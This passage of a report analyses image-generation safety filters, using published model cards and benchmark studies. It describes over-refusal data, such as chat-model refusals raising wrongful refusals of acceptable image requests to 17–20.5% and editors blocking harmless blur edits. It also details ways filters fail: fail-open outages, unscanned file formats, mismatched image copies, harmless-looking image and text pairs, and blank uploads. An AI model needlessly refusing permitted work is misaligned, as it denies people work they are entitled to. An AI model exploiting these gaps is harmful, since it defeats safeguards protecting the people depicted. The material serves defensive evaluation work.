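|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the check on the picture | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by the check on the prompt | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Missed pictures as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

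The filters did much worse in thinking mode, but users would have seen about the same share of unsafe pictures. OpenAI says it trained the thinking model to turn harmful requests into safe ones, so fewer forbidden pictures reached the filters. Those that remained were probably less obvious. The catch rate alone can therefore make a system look worse even when its generator produces fewer forbidden pictures.

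In standard mode, the check on the finished picture caught 129 forbidden pictures that the check on the prompt would have missed, and the check on the prompt caught 60 that the other would have missed. Both checks missed 27, compared with about 20 expected if they had failed independently, so their mistakes overlapped slightly.

Sora's 2024 results differ considerably. OpenAI reports that in a test on nudity and suggestive content with about 200 violating samples, input moderation stopped 97.25% and output moderation raised the total to 97.59%. The second stage therefore stopped roughly one more sample. The few samples left after the first stage may have been the hardest ones, but the result shows that a second check can add very little.

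Neither test gives a separate catch rate for the check on uploaded images, which is the step that matters most for uploads. In the Images 2.0 test, the picture check covers only generated images, and OpenAI gives no catch rate for the check on images going in. In the Sora test, the input figure does not separate text from uploaded pictures.

Results from different cards are hard to compare, even for the same product. In April, OpenAI reported that 0.87% of Images 2.0 pictures in standard mode were unsafe and escaped both checks. In September, it gave 1.64% for Images 2.0 as the baseline for its newer models. The prompts, the grading or the filter configuration must have differed, but OpenAI does not explain which. The September card also omits the results for each check, so readers cannot tell from the figures whether the newly listed joint analysis made a difference.

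### The cost of refusing more

In 2025, OpenAI published figures on how many harmless requests GPT-4o's image generation turned away, but the two 2026 cards do not include such figures. OpenAI tested the system first with only the filters on the prompt and the output, and then with refusals by the chat model as well. Each cell of the table gives the two results in that order, and 1 is a perfect score in both columns.

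| Test data | Avoided unsafe output | Avoided over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations by human testers | 0.955 → 0.971 | 0.941 → 0.856 |
| Automatically generated conversations | 0.969 → 0.975 | 0.899 → 0.830 |
| Text prompts based on real use | 0.929 → 0.932 | 0.996 → 0.993 |

On the automatically generated conversations, letting the chat model refuse reduced the rate of unsafe output from 3.1% to 2.5%, but raised the system's refusal rate for acceptable requests from 10.1% to 17.0%. The increase in needless refusals was much larger than the drop in unsafe output, although one sexual picture of a real person may do more harm than many needless refusals.

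In human testers' conversations involving violent, abusive and hateful pictures, OpenAI found that the chat model's refusals cut unsafe output from 8.6% to 4.8%, while wrongful refusals rose from 8.3% to 20.5%. OpenAI acknowledges that it is hard to distinguish harmful gore from violence in a documentary or a work of fiction, and a cautious chat model will refuse many requests for either.

Prompts based on real use produced far fewer wrongful refusals. People testing a filter ask for things close to the limit, so the 17.0% figure greatly overstates how often an ordinary user would have been wrongly refused. However, the prompts based on real use contained only text. Some of the automatically generated conversations included uploads, but OpenAI combined their results with the rest, so the effect of the chat model's refusals on edit requests is unknown.

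OpenAI measured both errors differently for Sora 2. It ran thousands of adversarial prompts through a version of the video model trained only to be helpful, then checked which outputs the filters would block. This comes closer to a true catch rate than the ratio for Images 2.5, because the model actually produced the unsafe videos. For self-harm, the filters blocked 99.7% of unsafe output, the highest rate in the test, but they wrongly blocked 5.4% of acceptable output, which was also the highest rate. For violence, they blocked 95.1% of unsafe output and 3.0% of acceptable output.

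### What Google publishes

Google's most detailed account of its image filters is a guide for programmers, Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen*. Imagen is a family of image generators that companies can build into their own products. The filters assess the text prompt, any uploaded image and every generated image. Programmers can adjust how strictly the service filters sensitive output and whether it may generate people, faces or children.

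They can also ask for scores in categories such as violence, weapons and illicit drugs, for both the uploaded image and the result. A score does not always lead to a block. Google calculates a health score, for example, but does not use it to filter images. Google also does not share the scores that some of its most sensitive filters produce.

The error messages are less informative about uploads. The service returns the same general error whether a filter rejects the text or the uploaded image, and the published codes have one label for both, "input (prompt)". In Google Cloud's example, the reason given is "sensitive words". A programmer might therefore rewrite the prompt when the filter had in fact rejected a customer's photo. When a filter blocks generated images, the service leaves them out unless the programmer has asked for a reason, so a request for four images may return two.

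None of this shows how often the filters are wrong, and neither do the model cards for the image generators in Google's Gemini family. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026), from June, compares picture quality on 13 measures, including doodle editing, and gives margins of error for each score. On safety, it lists the kinds of content Google forbids and the kinds of test Google ran, but gives no results. It describes the filters only as "product-level mitigations such as safety filtering". The same phrase appears, also without figures, in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026).

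When Google reports a safety result for images, it tends to give only a comparison with an earlier model. Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card* describes Imagen 4 as similar to or better than Imagen 3 in tests for violence, hate and sexual content. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* reports a change of −2.3% from Gemini 2.5 Flash in a test of text replies to images. Without the starting rate, readers cannot tell how often such replies break the policy.

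Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) covers Google's newer video model, which accepts uploaded images and can edit videos. The card likewise mentions "advanced production filters" without describing them. It does specify that Google has held back the model's ability to change what a person says in a video while it studies how to offer that feature safely.

### What xAI publishes

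xAI was late to publish safety reports at all. Fortune (2025) reported in July of that year that the company had released Grok 4 without a system card, although it said it had tested the model internally. xAI has since published cards for Grok models, but they are mainly about text.

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes input filters that reject certain requests, and names biological weapons, chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material as examples. Sexual images of adults are not among the examples, though xAI does not present the list as complete. Nor does it explain whether the filters examine uploaded pictures or only the accompanying words.

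According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), Grok takes in text and images but produces only text. On grok.com and x.com, it can call a separate tool, Grok Imagine, to generate pictures. xAI tested Grok 4.20 on several thousand forbidden requests in six languages and reports that it complied with almost none of them. The card contains no results for harmful uploads, edits or pictures made by Grok Imagine, so the refusal results don't measure the safety of the images that users receive.

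xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (August 2026) is longer but leaves the same gap. xAI reports that the model complied with 0.93% of harmful requests in general and with none in its child-safety tests. Filters for child sexual abuse material, self-harm and biological and chemical weapons operate "on some deployment surfaces", but xAI does not name those surfaces. When the card was published, Grok 4.6 was not yet available in the consumer apps or on X, where most people would use Grok to edit a photo.

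xAI does provide a way to complain about a picture that already exists. xAI's *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* covers generated images that show identifiable people in intimate or sexual settings without their consent, and explains how to report them from a Grok chat or from Grok Imagine.

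## How a missed or missing upload can lead to harmful output

Suppose a user attaches a photo that breaks the rules and asks a chatbot to edit it. The checks before generation can fail to stop the request in five ways:

- The classifier misjudges the photo.
- The check never runs.
- The check examines a different copy of the photo from the one the generator receives.
- Separate checks pass the photo and the instruction, although the two are harmful together.
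- No usable photo arrives, and the model makes up what it should have shown.

Manuals for cloud AI services document some of these failures, and researchers have measured others in models. The mismatch between copies is so far only an inference from how software generally fails.

### The arithmetic of two checks

The number of unsafe pictures that users see is:

unsafe results shown = unsafe requests × input miss rate × output miss rate among those already missed

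Here, an unsafe request is one that would produce an unsafe picture if nothing stopped it. The table applies the formula to 1,000 such requests, using invented miss rates.

| Situation | Missed by the input check | Of those, missed by the output check | Unsafe pictures shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The checks fail independently | 10% | 10% | 10 |
| Their mistakes overlap | 10% | 50% | 50 |
| The input check never runs | 100% | 10% | 100 |
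| Neither check runs | 100% | 100% | 1,000 |

The last factor is easy to get wrong because the two checks can miss the same pictures. If each check misses 100 of 1,000 unsafe pictures, and 50 of those are the same pictures, then 50 get past both checks. A developer who tested each check separately would find a 10% miss rate for both, multiply the two, and expect only 10 to get through. Depending on the overlap, the actual number can be anywhere from 0 to 100.

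OpenAI's test results allow a rough estimate of the last factor for two products. In the standard mode of Images 2.0, the output check missed 17% of what the prompt check had missed. In Sora, it missed about 88% of what input moderation had missed, though that figure rests on only five or six samples. The estimates differ so much that developers have to measure the overlap between the two checks' misses for each system.

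### Why both checks may miss the same picture

A shared blind spot is content that both the input check and the output check tend to miss. The obvious cause is using the same model for both. If the model misses a neo-Nazi tattoo in an uploaded photo and the user asks only for a brighter version, the output will look nearly the same, so the model will probably miss the tattoo again.

Two different models can miss the same kinds of harm if they follow the same policy or learned from the same examples. If the policy omits a kind of harm, neither model has a rule against it. Similarly, both models may learn to mistake real wounds for stage make-up if the people who labelled the training pictures often did so.

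Even models from different companies make the same mistakes more often than chance predicts. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They did so substantially more often when they shared a developer or a base architecture, and also when they were individually accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after correcting for accuracy, and warned that using a different architecture may not be enough to make their mistakes less alike. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two kinds of automated grader and found that they made mistakes on the same cases, so chaining them helped little. These results make shared blind spots in image filters likely, but they come from models answering questions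 and grading text, so they don't show how large those blind spots are.

Agreement between two checks is weaker evidence than it seems, because both can pass a picture for the same wrong reason. Methods that estimate error rates from how often models agree usually assume independent mistakes, and *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that these methods fail when models share errors. The checks' scores won't reveal a shared error, so someone has to look at the picture.

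Using one model for both checks, as OpenAI does in Images 2.5, still has advantages. Users are less likely to have an upload accepted and the result blocked because two models apply the same rule differently. One model is also cheaper to train, test and update than two. Amazon's cloud service offers a similar convenience by letting developers apply the same filter settings to prompts and responses, according to AWS's *Block harmful images with content filters*.

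The third reason is that a model which has examined the upload and the instruction can compare the result with them and detect, for example, that someone's clothes have been removed. But a different model could make the same comparison if it were given the upload and the instruction.

A reasonable compromise would be to keep one main model and add a second for the most serious categories. The developer should choose the second model by its results on pictures the first one missed, since a high overall score may come from catching the same easy cases as the first. Human reviewers could also examine a random sample of the pictures that neither model flagged.

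### The classifier misjudges the upload

Classifier errors are the best-documented of the five failures, and better image recognition alone will not fix them. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) tested three vision-language models on 60 pairs of images. The models correctly answered a question about what was visible for 48 to 51 of the pairs, but gave the right safety verdicts for only 15 to 28. In 61 of the 78 cases where a model judged an unsafe image safe, it had correctly answered the question about the image's content. For instance, a model might recognize an open flame beside a curtain and still judge the scene safe.

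The threshold was part of the problem. The models scored an unsafe image higher than a safe one about four times in five, so a lower threshold would have caught more of the unsafe images but also flagged more safe ones.

The output check's task depends on what the chatbot does with the upload. After a neutral edit, the check has to recognize the same content that the input check missed, though the image may now be sharper. If the edit adds harm, as when the user asks for more blood, the edited image contains new harmful content that the check could detect. If the chatbot only describes the upload, the check has to evaluate text, and a calm, factual description of an abusive photo may contain few words that a text filter would flag.

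Developers can reduce these misses by training the classifier on its past mistakes, lowering the threshold for edit requests, and sending images with middling scores to a different model. Missed uploads can still lead to harmful output, because every classifier makes some errors.

### The check does not run

Software that depends on a separate check needs a rule for what to do when the check crashes or takes too long. A system that fails open proceeds without the check, while one that fails closed stops. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of software weaknesses, classifies failing open as a design flaw. It says systems are designed this way to "fail functional", which keeps administration and support costs down, and warns that failing open gives administrators a false sense of security.

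Several AI services fail open by design, and their manuals explain how.

Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* covers the filters for OpenAI models, including image generators, on the company's Azure cloud. If the filtering system is down or cannot finish in time, the request completes without filtering. In Microsoft's example, the reply carries the usual success code even though the model's output was not filtered. The reply also includes an error message indicating this, which Microsoft advises programmers to check for.

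Google sells a screening service called Model Armor, which companies can connect to Gemini models. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the platform continues without screening if Model Armor is unreachable, has an error, or is not available in the region. This can occasionally expose unscreened prompts or responses, according to the manual. Permission and quota problems still produce an error when the service is set to block violations.

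OpenAI's *Quickstart* describes Guardrails, a toolkit that lets programmers add their own checks. If a check fails to run, for example because its settings name an invalid model, the toolkit by default continues and reports that the check was not triggered. It reports the same result when a check runs and finds nothing wrong, so a misconfigured check could go unnoticed for a long time. OpenAI calls this default mode "fail-safe", although MITRE uses "failing safe" for the opposite behavior. In the alternative mode, "fail-secure", the toolkit raises an error.

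These manuals are for programmers who build their own products. They do not describe what ChatGPT or the Gemini app does when a check on an upload times out.

A filter can also run normally without examining the upload. Google Cloud states that the Model Armor integration does not support screening prompts or responses that contain documents or images. Amazon's filter checks text by default, but developers must switch on image checking. A developer who sees either filter block abusive text could easily assume that it checks images too.

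Content passing between the chat model and its tools can also go unfiltered. Microsoft gives the example of an agent, a model that can use tools, with violence detection on the user's message and the final reply but not on tool calls. The service then doesn't scan what the model sends to a tool or what the tool returns. If the tool were an image generator, the chat model's request to it would not be scanned.

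When the input check does not run, the output check has to catch everything, and in the invented example 100 unsafe pictures get through instead of 10. The result would be worse if both checks relied on the same service. Azure runs prompts and replies through one set of classifiers, and Model Armor also screens both, so a single outage could in principle disable both checks. Running the output check on separate infrastructure would reduce that risk. The software should also withhold a picture until it receives a pass, and not count a missing result as one.

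### The cost of stopping

Failing closed is safer for any one request, but most of the uploads it blocks are harmless. In the earlier example, 1,000 of a million uploads violate the policy. If the check fails at random for one upload in a thousand, a system that fails open lets about 1,000 uploads through unchecked, of which about one violates the policy. A system that fails closed blocks that one, along with about 999 harmless uploads. As with a lower threshold, whether this is worthwhile depends on how serious the violation is, and also on how likely the output check is to catch it anyway.

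The trade-off between failing open and failing closed changes if failures are not random. If the system fails open during a long outage, every violating upload goes unchecked, and some users may notice and send more of them. If it fails closed, no one can use image uploads until the check works again.

LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests from an application to various AI models, provides an example of failing closed. According to LiteLLM's *Bedrock Guardrails*, the gateway can send uploads to Amazon's filter before the model answers. By default, it refuses any attachment the filter cannot scan, including PDF, GIF and WebP files, images sent as a link, and images above the size limit. Requests with an image also fail if Amazon's service is unreachable. Someone who uploads a harmless holiday photo in WebP format gets an error, and a more accurate classifier would not help because it would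 never receive the photo.

Programmers can change a setting to let such files through unscanned. This restores the service but again lets unchecked images reach the generator. Converting the photo to PNG and scanning that copy would avoid both problems, as long as the generator received the same copy.

Capacity limits create a similar choice. AWS sets a default limit of 25 images per second, which customers cannot change, so a busy service needs a rule for images over that limit. It could make the user wait, use a second checker, refuse the image or let it through.

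A service can apply different rules to different kinds of content. LiteLLM's connection to Google's Model Armor, described in LiteLLM's *Google Cloud Model Armor*, blocks documents that it cannot scan but passes inline images through, because Model Armor's file scanner does not support them. For a chatbot that edits photos, it would make more sense to be stricter with images than with documents. MITRE recommends dividing a system so that a failure in one part does not affect the whole. A chatbot could therefore suspend image editing while its image check is down and keep answering text questions.

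Speed is another reason developers give checks a short time limit. Both LiteLLM and OpenAI's toolkit can run an input check at the same time as the model to save time. With LiteLLM, the user receives nothing until the check finishes, so a blocked request wastes some computing but the user never sees the result. Showing a text reply word by word before the output check finishes is riskier. LiteLLM describes this as "detect-and-log, not prevention", since the user has already read the words when the check flags them.

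### The check and the generator receive different copies

A service may run its safety classifier on a small copy of a photo to save time, then give the generator the full-size original. A hateful symbol that is clear in the original may be only a smudge in the copy. The classifier would then correctly pass the copy, but the generator would still receive the image with the symbol clearly visible.

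Software engineers call the general problem an interpretation conflict. MITRE's *Interpretation Conflict* defines it as one product handling inputs or steps differently from another, and acting incorrectly because it misjudges the other's state. No manual cited here reports such a failure in a chatbot, so applying the idea to uploads is an inference, but file limits make it plausible. Amazon's filter accepts images of up to 4 MB and 8,000 pixels on a side. A product that receives a larger photo has to refuse it, leave it unchecked or check a smaller copy.

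The output check has one advantage here, because it examines the picture the generator made. It would have to catch a detail that the input check never received. If the service also shrinks the finished picture before checking it, the detail may be lost again.

The service can prevent this failure by decoding and resizing each upload once and giving the same pixels to the check and the generator. The developer then has to choose between a slower check on large images and lower-quality edits. Checking a large photo in overlapping sections would preserve the detail, but it would take more computation and could separate things that are harmful only together.

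### The picture and the instruction pass separately

A filter that checks the photo and the words separately would pass both parts of the earlier request to put the user's neighbour in a prison uniform, and the generator would produce an image that falsely presents the neighbour as a criminal.

The output check may not catch the problem either. A man in a prison uniform is an ordinary picture, and it doesn't show that he is a real person who has committed no crime. To judge the result, the check would need the original photo and the user's instruction.

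*Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) measured a closely related weakness. It tested sets of images that are harmless individually but harmful together, as might happen when a user attaches several reference pictures. The table shows the results for four moderation services and three general-purpose models when the images were joined into a single image.

| System | Unsafe combinations caught | Safe combinations wrongly flagged |
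|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's moderation service | 10% | 5% |
| OpenAI's moderation model | 16% | 3% |
| Baidu's moderation service | 22% | 3% |
| Tencent's moderation service | 30% | 17% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 10% |

The moderation services received all the images at once and still missed most of the unsafe combinations. A check therefore has to receive the whole request and also work out how its parts relate. The general-purpose models did much better, but most of them also raised more false alarms, and they probably cost more to run on every upload.

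The obvious remedy is a joint check like the one OpenAI lists for Images 2.5, with the upload and the instruction also passed to the output check. This is hard to test because the wording of a request alone often reveals whether it is harmful, as *HoliSafe* showed. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) found the same flaw in another test set, where a small classifier separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly even when the model received a blank grey image instead of the photo.

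The study then used a fairer test made of groups of four, each crossing a safe and a hazardous scene with a request to observe and a request to act. For example, the picture might show a ladder beside a garden wall or a power line, and the user might ask what is in the picture or how to climb up. Only climbing beside the power line is dangerous. A rule based only on the text cannot distinguish the two climbing requests, and a rule based only on the picture cannot distinguish the two power-line requests, so neither can rank the dangerous case first in more than half the groups. A classifier trained on one model's internal representation of the picture and text together did so in 95.8% of groups. At least in this controlled setting, the model had the information needed to judge the two together. Deployed image editors may not use such information, and tests suggest that several largely neglect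 the picture.

### The upload is absent or blank

An upload can fail to arrive or arrive as a blank image. The image check then has nothing to flag, but the user's instruction still refers to a photo, and the model may respond as if it had received one.

Vision-language models answer questions about images confidently, and often correctly, when no image is provided. *Mirage Probes* (2026) attributes this finding to Asadi and colleagues, who introduced the term "mirage" for it. The model can often guess the answer from the question. For example, "red" is usually correct when someone asks what colour the fire engine is.

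In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) replaced the images with blanks in 9,000 tests across nine open-weight models, whose internal workings outsiders can examine. The models clearly refused in 47.8% of the tests. In another 28.1%, measurements suggested that the model detected the blank image but made up an answer anyway. Four-fifths of those answers contained no sign that the image was blank, so neither a user nor a text filter could have told from the wording. Results varied widely by model. The Qwen3-VL models refused in 93–98% of the tests, while Pixtral-12B committed to an answer in 72%.

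These experiments concern written answers. An image generator asked to restore a missing photo could similarly invent the whole scene. This is an inference, and a later case of blank photos bears on it directly. Any harm in the result would come from the instruction, the earlier conversation or details the model invented, and only the output check would examine an actual picture. That check would have to catch forbidden content as well as ordinary-looking "restored" photos of people who never existed, which content policies rarely describe.

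Simple software checks can prevent much of the harmful output that starts this way. Before calling the generator for an edit, the system can check that a file has arrived, opens, and is not a single flat colour. If any check fails, the chatbot should ask the user to attach the photo again. Unlike a safety classifier, these checks don't judge content and should rarely reject a real photo. They would need an exception for users who deliberately upload a plain background.

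Training can also help. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) paired questions with the right image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same type, and an unrelated image, and trained a model to answer only when it had the right one. This eliminated made-up answers to blank images, but the model also declined to answer about some valid images. The remaining errors came from wrong images of the same type, such as another patient's scan. A test for missing or blank files would not catch these errors either, because the wrong scan is still an intact file.

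## What controlled tests of editing systems found

Outside researchers cannot inspect a commercial image editor's filters directly, but they can send it a photo with an instruction, change one of the two, and see whether the response changes. Yang and colleagues did this thousands of times for EditSafetyBench, a test they published in November 2026.

### The same instructions for safe and unsafe images

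The test uses 660 images from *UnsafeBench*, the labelled collection that earlier researchers built to compare classifiers. For each of eleven categories of harm, Yang and colleagues chose 30 unsafe images and 30 safe ones, half of them AI-generated. They paired every image with the same nine instructions, which makes 5,940 requests:

- Three neutral instructions ask for better quality, adjusted brightness and contrast, or a tighter crop.
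- Three risk-reducing instructions ask the system to blur or hide sensitive details, or to make the picture suitable for a general audience.
- Three harmful instructions ask it to add unsafe content, or to make unsafe content more prominent or persuasive. The researchers withhold the exact wording.

Suppose an editing system brightens a photo of a chef holding a knife but refuses to brighten a photo of a stabbing. The instruction is the same both times, so the difference must come from the picture. If the second instruction had mentioned the wound, testers couldn't have told whether the word or the picture caused the refusal. Sending all nine instructions with the same photo shows how much the wording matters.

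The design doesn't isolate harm perfectly, because the safe and unsafe images can differ in other ways, such as whether they show people. To get clear-cut examples, the researchers chose the safe images that OpenAI's moderation endpoint scored lowest and the unsafe images it scored highest. That endpoint doesn't check images for hate or spam, so its scores couldn't identify the clearest examples of either. The labels in those categories rely on *UnsafeBench*'s annotators, who agreed with one another only moderately.

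### The words mattered more than the picture

Yang and colleagues sent the requests to Google's gemini-2.5-flash-image, OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini, and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen image editor, one that Alibaba hosts and one that the researchers ran on their own machines. The table shows the percentage of requests that each system blocked, counting both refusals and errors that persisted after several attempts. Each row covers 990 requests per system.

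| Image | Instruction | Gemini | GPT | Qwen, hosted | Qwen, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Neutral | 10.6% | 6.8% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Safe | Risk-reducing | 11.2% | 7.2% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Safe | Harmful | 86.9% | 81.5% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Unsafe | Neutral | 24.2% | 22.4% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Unsafe | Risk-reducing | 20.2% | 20.5% | 11.0% | 0% |
| Unsafe | Harmful | 87.3% | 81.7% | 12.3% | 0% |

Gemini blocked 87.1% of the requests with harmful wording and GPT blocked 81.6%, counting safe and unsafe images together. When the image was unsafe but the wording was neutral, they blocked only 24.2% and 22.4%.

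Switching from neutral to harmful wording with a safe image raised Gemini's block rate by 76 percentage points and GPT's by 75. Switching from a safe image to an unsafe one with neutral wording raised Gemini's block rate by 14 points and GPT's by 16.

When the wording was harmful, the image made almost no difference. Replacing a safe image with an unsafe one changed the result by 0.4 percentage points for Gemini (four of 990 requests) and 0.2 for GPT (two of 990). Yang and colleagues conclude that the intent of the text overrides the risk in the image.

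Much of that near-zero difference can be explained by how few requests with harmful wording get through at all. On neutral edits, Gemini allowed 89.4% of requests with safe images and 75.8% with unsafe ones, so an unsafe image blocked about 15% of the requests that would otherwise have gone through. With harmful wording, only 13.1% of requests went through even when the image was safe. If Gemini checks the words and the image separately, and the image check works exactly as before, an unsafe image would lower that to 11.1%, a difference of only 2 points. The same calculation for GPT gives 3 points. The measured differences are smaller still, but with groups of this size that could plausibly be chance. The wording clearly had more influence than the image, but the test doesn't establish that harmful wording makes these systems ignore the image.

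The results for harmful wording also depend heavily on the choice of the three instructions. GPT refused every request with one instruction and allowed 33% with another, even though OpenAI's moderation endpoint gave both the same score. Yang and colleagues suspect that a single word triggered the refusals. GPT must have allowed about 22% of requests with the third instruction to produce the published average refusal rate of 81.6%. With three other instructions, that average could easily have been 70% or 95%.

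The accompanying text also affected the moderation endpoint's scores. The unsafe images averaged 0.326 alone and 0.195 with a neutral instruction. A programmer who scores only the image and instruction together could therefore miss an image that would have exceeded the threshold alone.

### Sexual images account for about half the effect

Unsafe images lowered the share of allowed requests much more in the sexual category than in most others, which the average does not show. Across all nine instructions, Gemini allowed 65.2% of requests with safe images from the sexual category and 24.4% with unsafe ones. GPT allowed 60.4% and 14.8%, respectively. For hate, GPT allowed slightly more requests with unsafe images (68.1%) than with safe ones (65.9%).

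Sexual images make up one eleventh of the unsafe set. The published rates imply that they account for 48% of the extra requests that Gemini blocked because an image was unsafe, 43% of those that GPT blocked and 52% of those that the hosted Qwen service blocked. This fits the classifier studies, in which nudity was much easier to detect than hate. It also shows that a system can respond strongly to an image when its developer has a working classifier.

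The systems differed most on political images. GPT allowed 70.4% of requests with unsafe political images, and Gemini allowed 34.8%. A system that accepted every neutral and risk-reducing edit, and blocked harmful wording at GPT's usual rate, would allow about 73%, so whether a picture was political seems to have had almost no effect on GPT's decisions. Gemini must have blocked roughly half of the neutral and risk-reducing edits. Based on the written policies, one would expect GPT to block more, since OpenAI's rules explicitly cover political content and Google's do not.

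### Qwen with and without Alibaba's service

The hosted Qwen service is based on a model that anyone can download, so comparing the two suggests what the surrounding service adds. The downloaded model edited everything. The hosted service never refused in words, but 1.7% of requests with safe images and 11.8% of those with unsafe images returned an error that persisted when the researchers tried again.

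The hosted service's errors appear to be triggered by the image, mostly by nudity, rather than by the wording of the request. In Yang and colleagues' figures, harmful wording barely changed the block rate, from 1.5% to 2.1% with safe images and from 12.0% to 12.3% with unsafe ones. An unsafe image raised the rate by about ten points, whatever the instruction, and the service blocked 61.9% of requests with unsafe sexual images. Yang and colleagues interpret the results differently. They see a weaker version of the Gemini and GPT pattern and suggest that the service filters text. The errors include no reason, so the cause given here remains a guess.

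One of the three commercial services in the study *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* relied more on checking the image than the text. It also let through more than 87% of harmful instructions on unsafe images, so checking the image alone doesn't solve the problem either.

### Harmless edits that the systems blocked

Yang and colleagues report over-blocking rates of 14.0% for Gemini and 11.5% for GPT. These rates cover neutral and risk-reducing edits of safe images, as well as risk-reducing edits of unsafe images.

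The last group raises the average. Gemini and GPT each blocked about one in five requests to blur, hide or tone down something in an unsafe image, only slightly less often than they blocked neutral edits of the same images. A charity worker who wants to obscure the injuries in a photo before showing it to donors could have the request blocked. *VisualErase* (2026) describes a similar case, in which one of OpenAI's image services rejected a request to make a celebrity's face unrecognizable on the grounds that the photo showed a public figure. This is a single example, but it shows how a rule meant to protect people in photos can block an edit that would hide their identity.

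A smaller control test is more relevant to ordinary users. The researchers sent 200 everyday photos from MagicBrush, a dataset for image-editing research, with the same nine instructions. Gemini blocked 3.6% of the harmless edits and GPT blocked 0.7%.

The paper compares these rates with the 14.0% and 11.5% above, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the everyday set contains no unsafe images. On the benchmark's safe images alone, the rates in the table are 10.9% for Gemini and 7.0% for GPT, so the drop on the everyday set is still large. A likely reason is that the benchmark's safe images touch on sensitive subjects. A picture of a toy gun, for instance, may be harmless but still resemble pictures that a filter should stop.

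GPT blocked 68.5% of harmful instructions on everyday photos, compared with 81.5% on the benchmark's safe images. The instructions were worded the same, so the difference of 13 percentage points seems to come from the subject of the picture. This also weakens the claim that the picture stops mattering once the wording is harmful.

### Should an editor refuse to brighten a violent photo?

EditSafetyBench would count a system as successful for refusing to brighten a photo of a bombed street for a newspaper, or to crop a photo of an injured protester for a human rights group.

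The problem goes beyond news photos because the categories are broad. The political category includes politicians, ballot boxes and protests, and the health category includes people who are ill. An image labeled "unsafe" could therefore be an ordinary press photo or a snapshot from a hospital visit, which most people would want an editing system to brighten if asked. A perfect system would block fewer than 100% of these neutral edits, but nobody knows the right figure.

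The 24.2% and 22.4% figures are therefore better used to measure how much the picture influences the decision. They are poor measures of how unsafe the systems are. A more useful benchmark would have people decide in advance what a good system should do with each picture and instruction. It could then distinguish refusing to sharpen a sexual photo of a real person, which is easy to defend, from refusing to sharpen a photo of a ballot box.

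### Allowing a request is not the same as producing harm

EditSafetyBench records only whether the system returned an image. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) grades the content of the results. It starts from descriptions of harmful scenes, each rewritten for several tasks. In the editing task, the starting image and the instruction both look harmless, and the harm appears only when the system combines them.

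Three AI models rated the outputs, and their average ratings closely followed those of human reviewers on a sample. The table shows the percentage of requests that led to a harmful picture.

| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| Picture from text alone | 26.4% | 44.0% |
| Edit of one image | 29.0% | 51.6% |
| Picture combining several images | 34.8% | 43.5% |
| Several rounds of editing | 31.3% | 53.9% |

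All four tasks aim at the same scenes, so comparing the first two rows shows roughly what an upload adds. Putting part of the request into a picture raised the rate of harmful results by 2.6 points for GPT-5 and 7.6 points for Gemini, a modest increase over an already high rate for text. These requests were meant to be hard to recognize, so the percentages are a poor guide to everyday use. They also depend on the judge, since one found harm in 51% of Gemini's edits and another in 59%.

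Lee, Cho and their team found, as EditSafetyBench did, that the systems handled sexual material relatively well and violence badly.

An editor can also accept a request and then not do what the user asked. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested three open-weight editors, including the Qwen model that allowed everything in EditSafetyBench. They used 84 portraits and 20 instructions, such as showing the person as a doctor or a wheelchair user. Human raters scored how well the edits matched the requests on a scale from 1 to 5, and one editor averaged 2.97, even though EditSafetyBench would have counted all of its pictures as allowed.

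The editing systems also made changes that nobody had requested. According to the AI judges, 62–71% of the edited portraits had lighter skin than the originals. The rate was 72–75% for Indian and Black people and 44% for White people. Human raters saw a smaller shift on average but confirmed that it differed by race. A content filter would pass these pictures because nothing in them is forbidden.

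### The same request can get a different answer

EditSafetyBench seems to have recorded one answer per request and repeated only requests that failed for technical reasons. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) tested the same two Gemini and GPT models and sent each request up to five times. They asked the models to edit 1,002 AI-generated faces so that each person looked like a member of a particular racial group and either gay or straight.

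GPT sometimes refused a request and then accepted the identical request on another try. A single run can therefore misclassify a request, although such errors should partly cancel out over 990 requests. They matter more for individual examples and for small groups, such as one instruction in one category.

The choice of pictures also affected how often GPT refused. It refused 17% of the requests with faces from one collection and 30% with faces from another, though all the faces were ordinary portraits. Gemini refused only 5 of 8,016 requests, but it was stricter than GPT in EditSafetyBench, so a ranking from one set of requests may not hold for another.

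Datta and colleagues also asked the systems to make people look as if they had a criminal record, and both complied more than 97% of the time. This suggests that these two models would often let a user turn an ordinary portrait into a false accusation, as in the earlier example of the neighbour in a prison uniform. However, the faces were artificial, and a filter that recognizes real people might respond differently.

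The systems refused more than 90% of the time when asked in words which of two people was more likely to be gay. Yet when asked to edit a person to look gay, Gemini almost always did so, and GPT usually did. A chatbot's text replies are therefore weak evidence of what its image editor will do.

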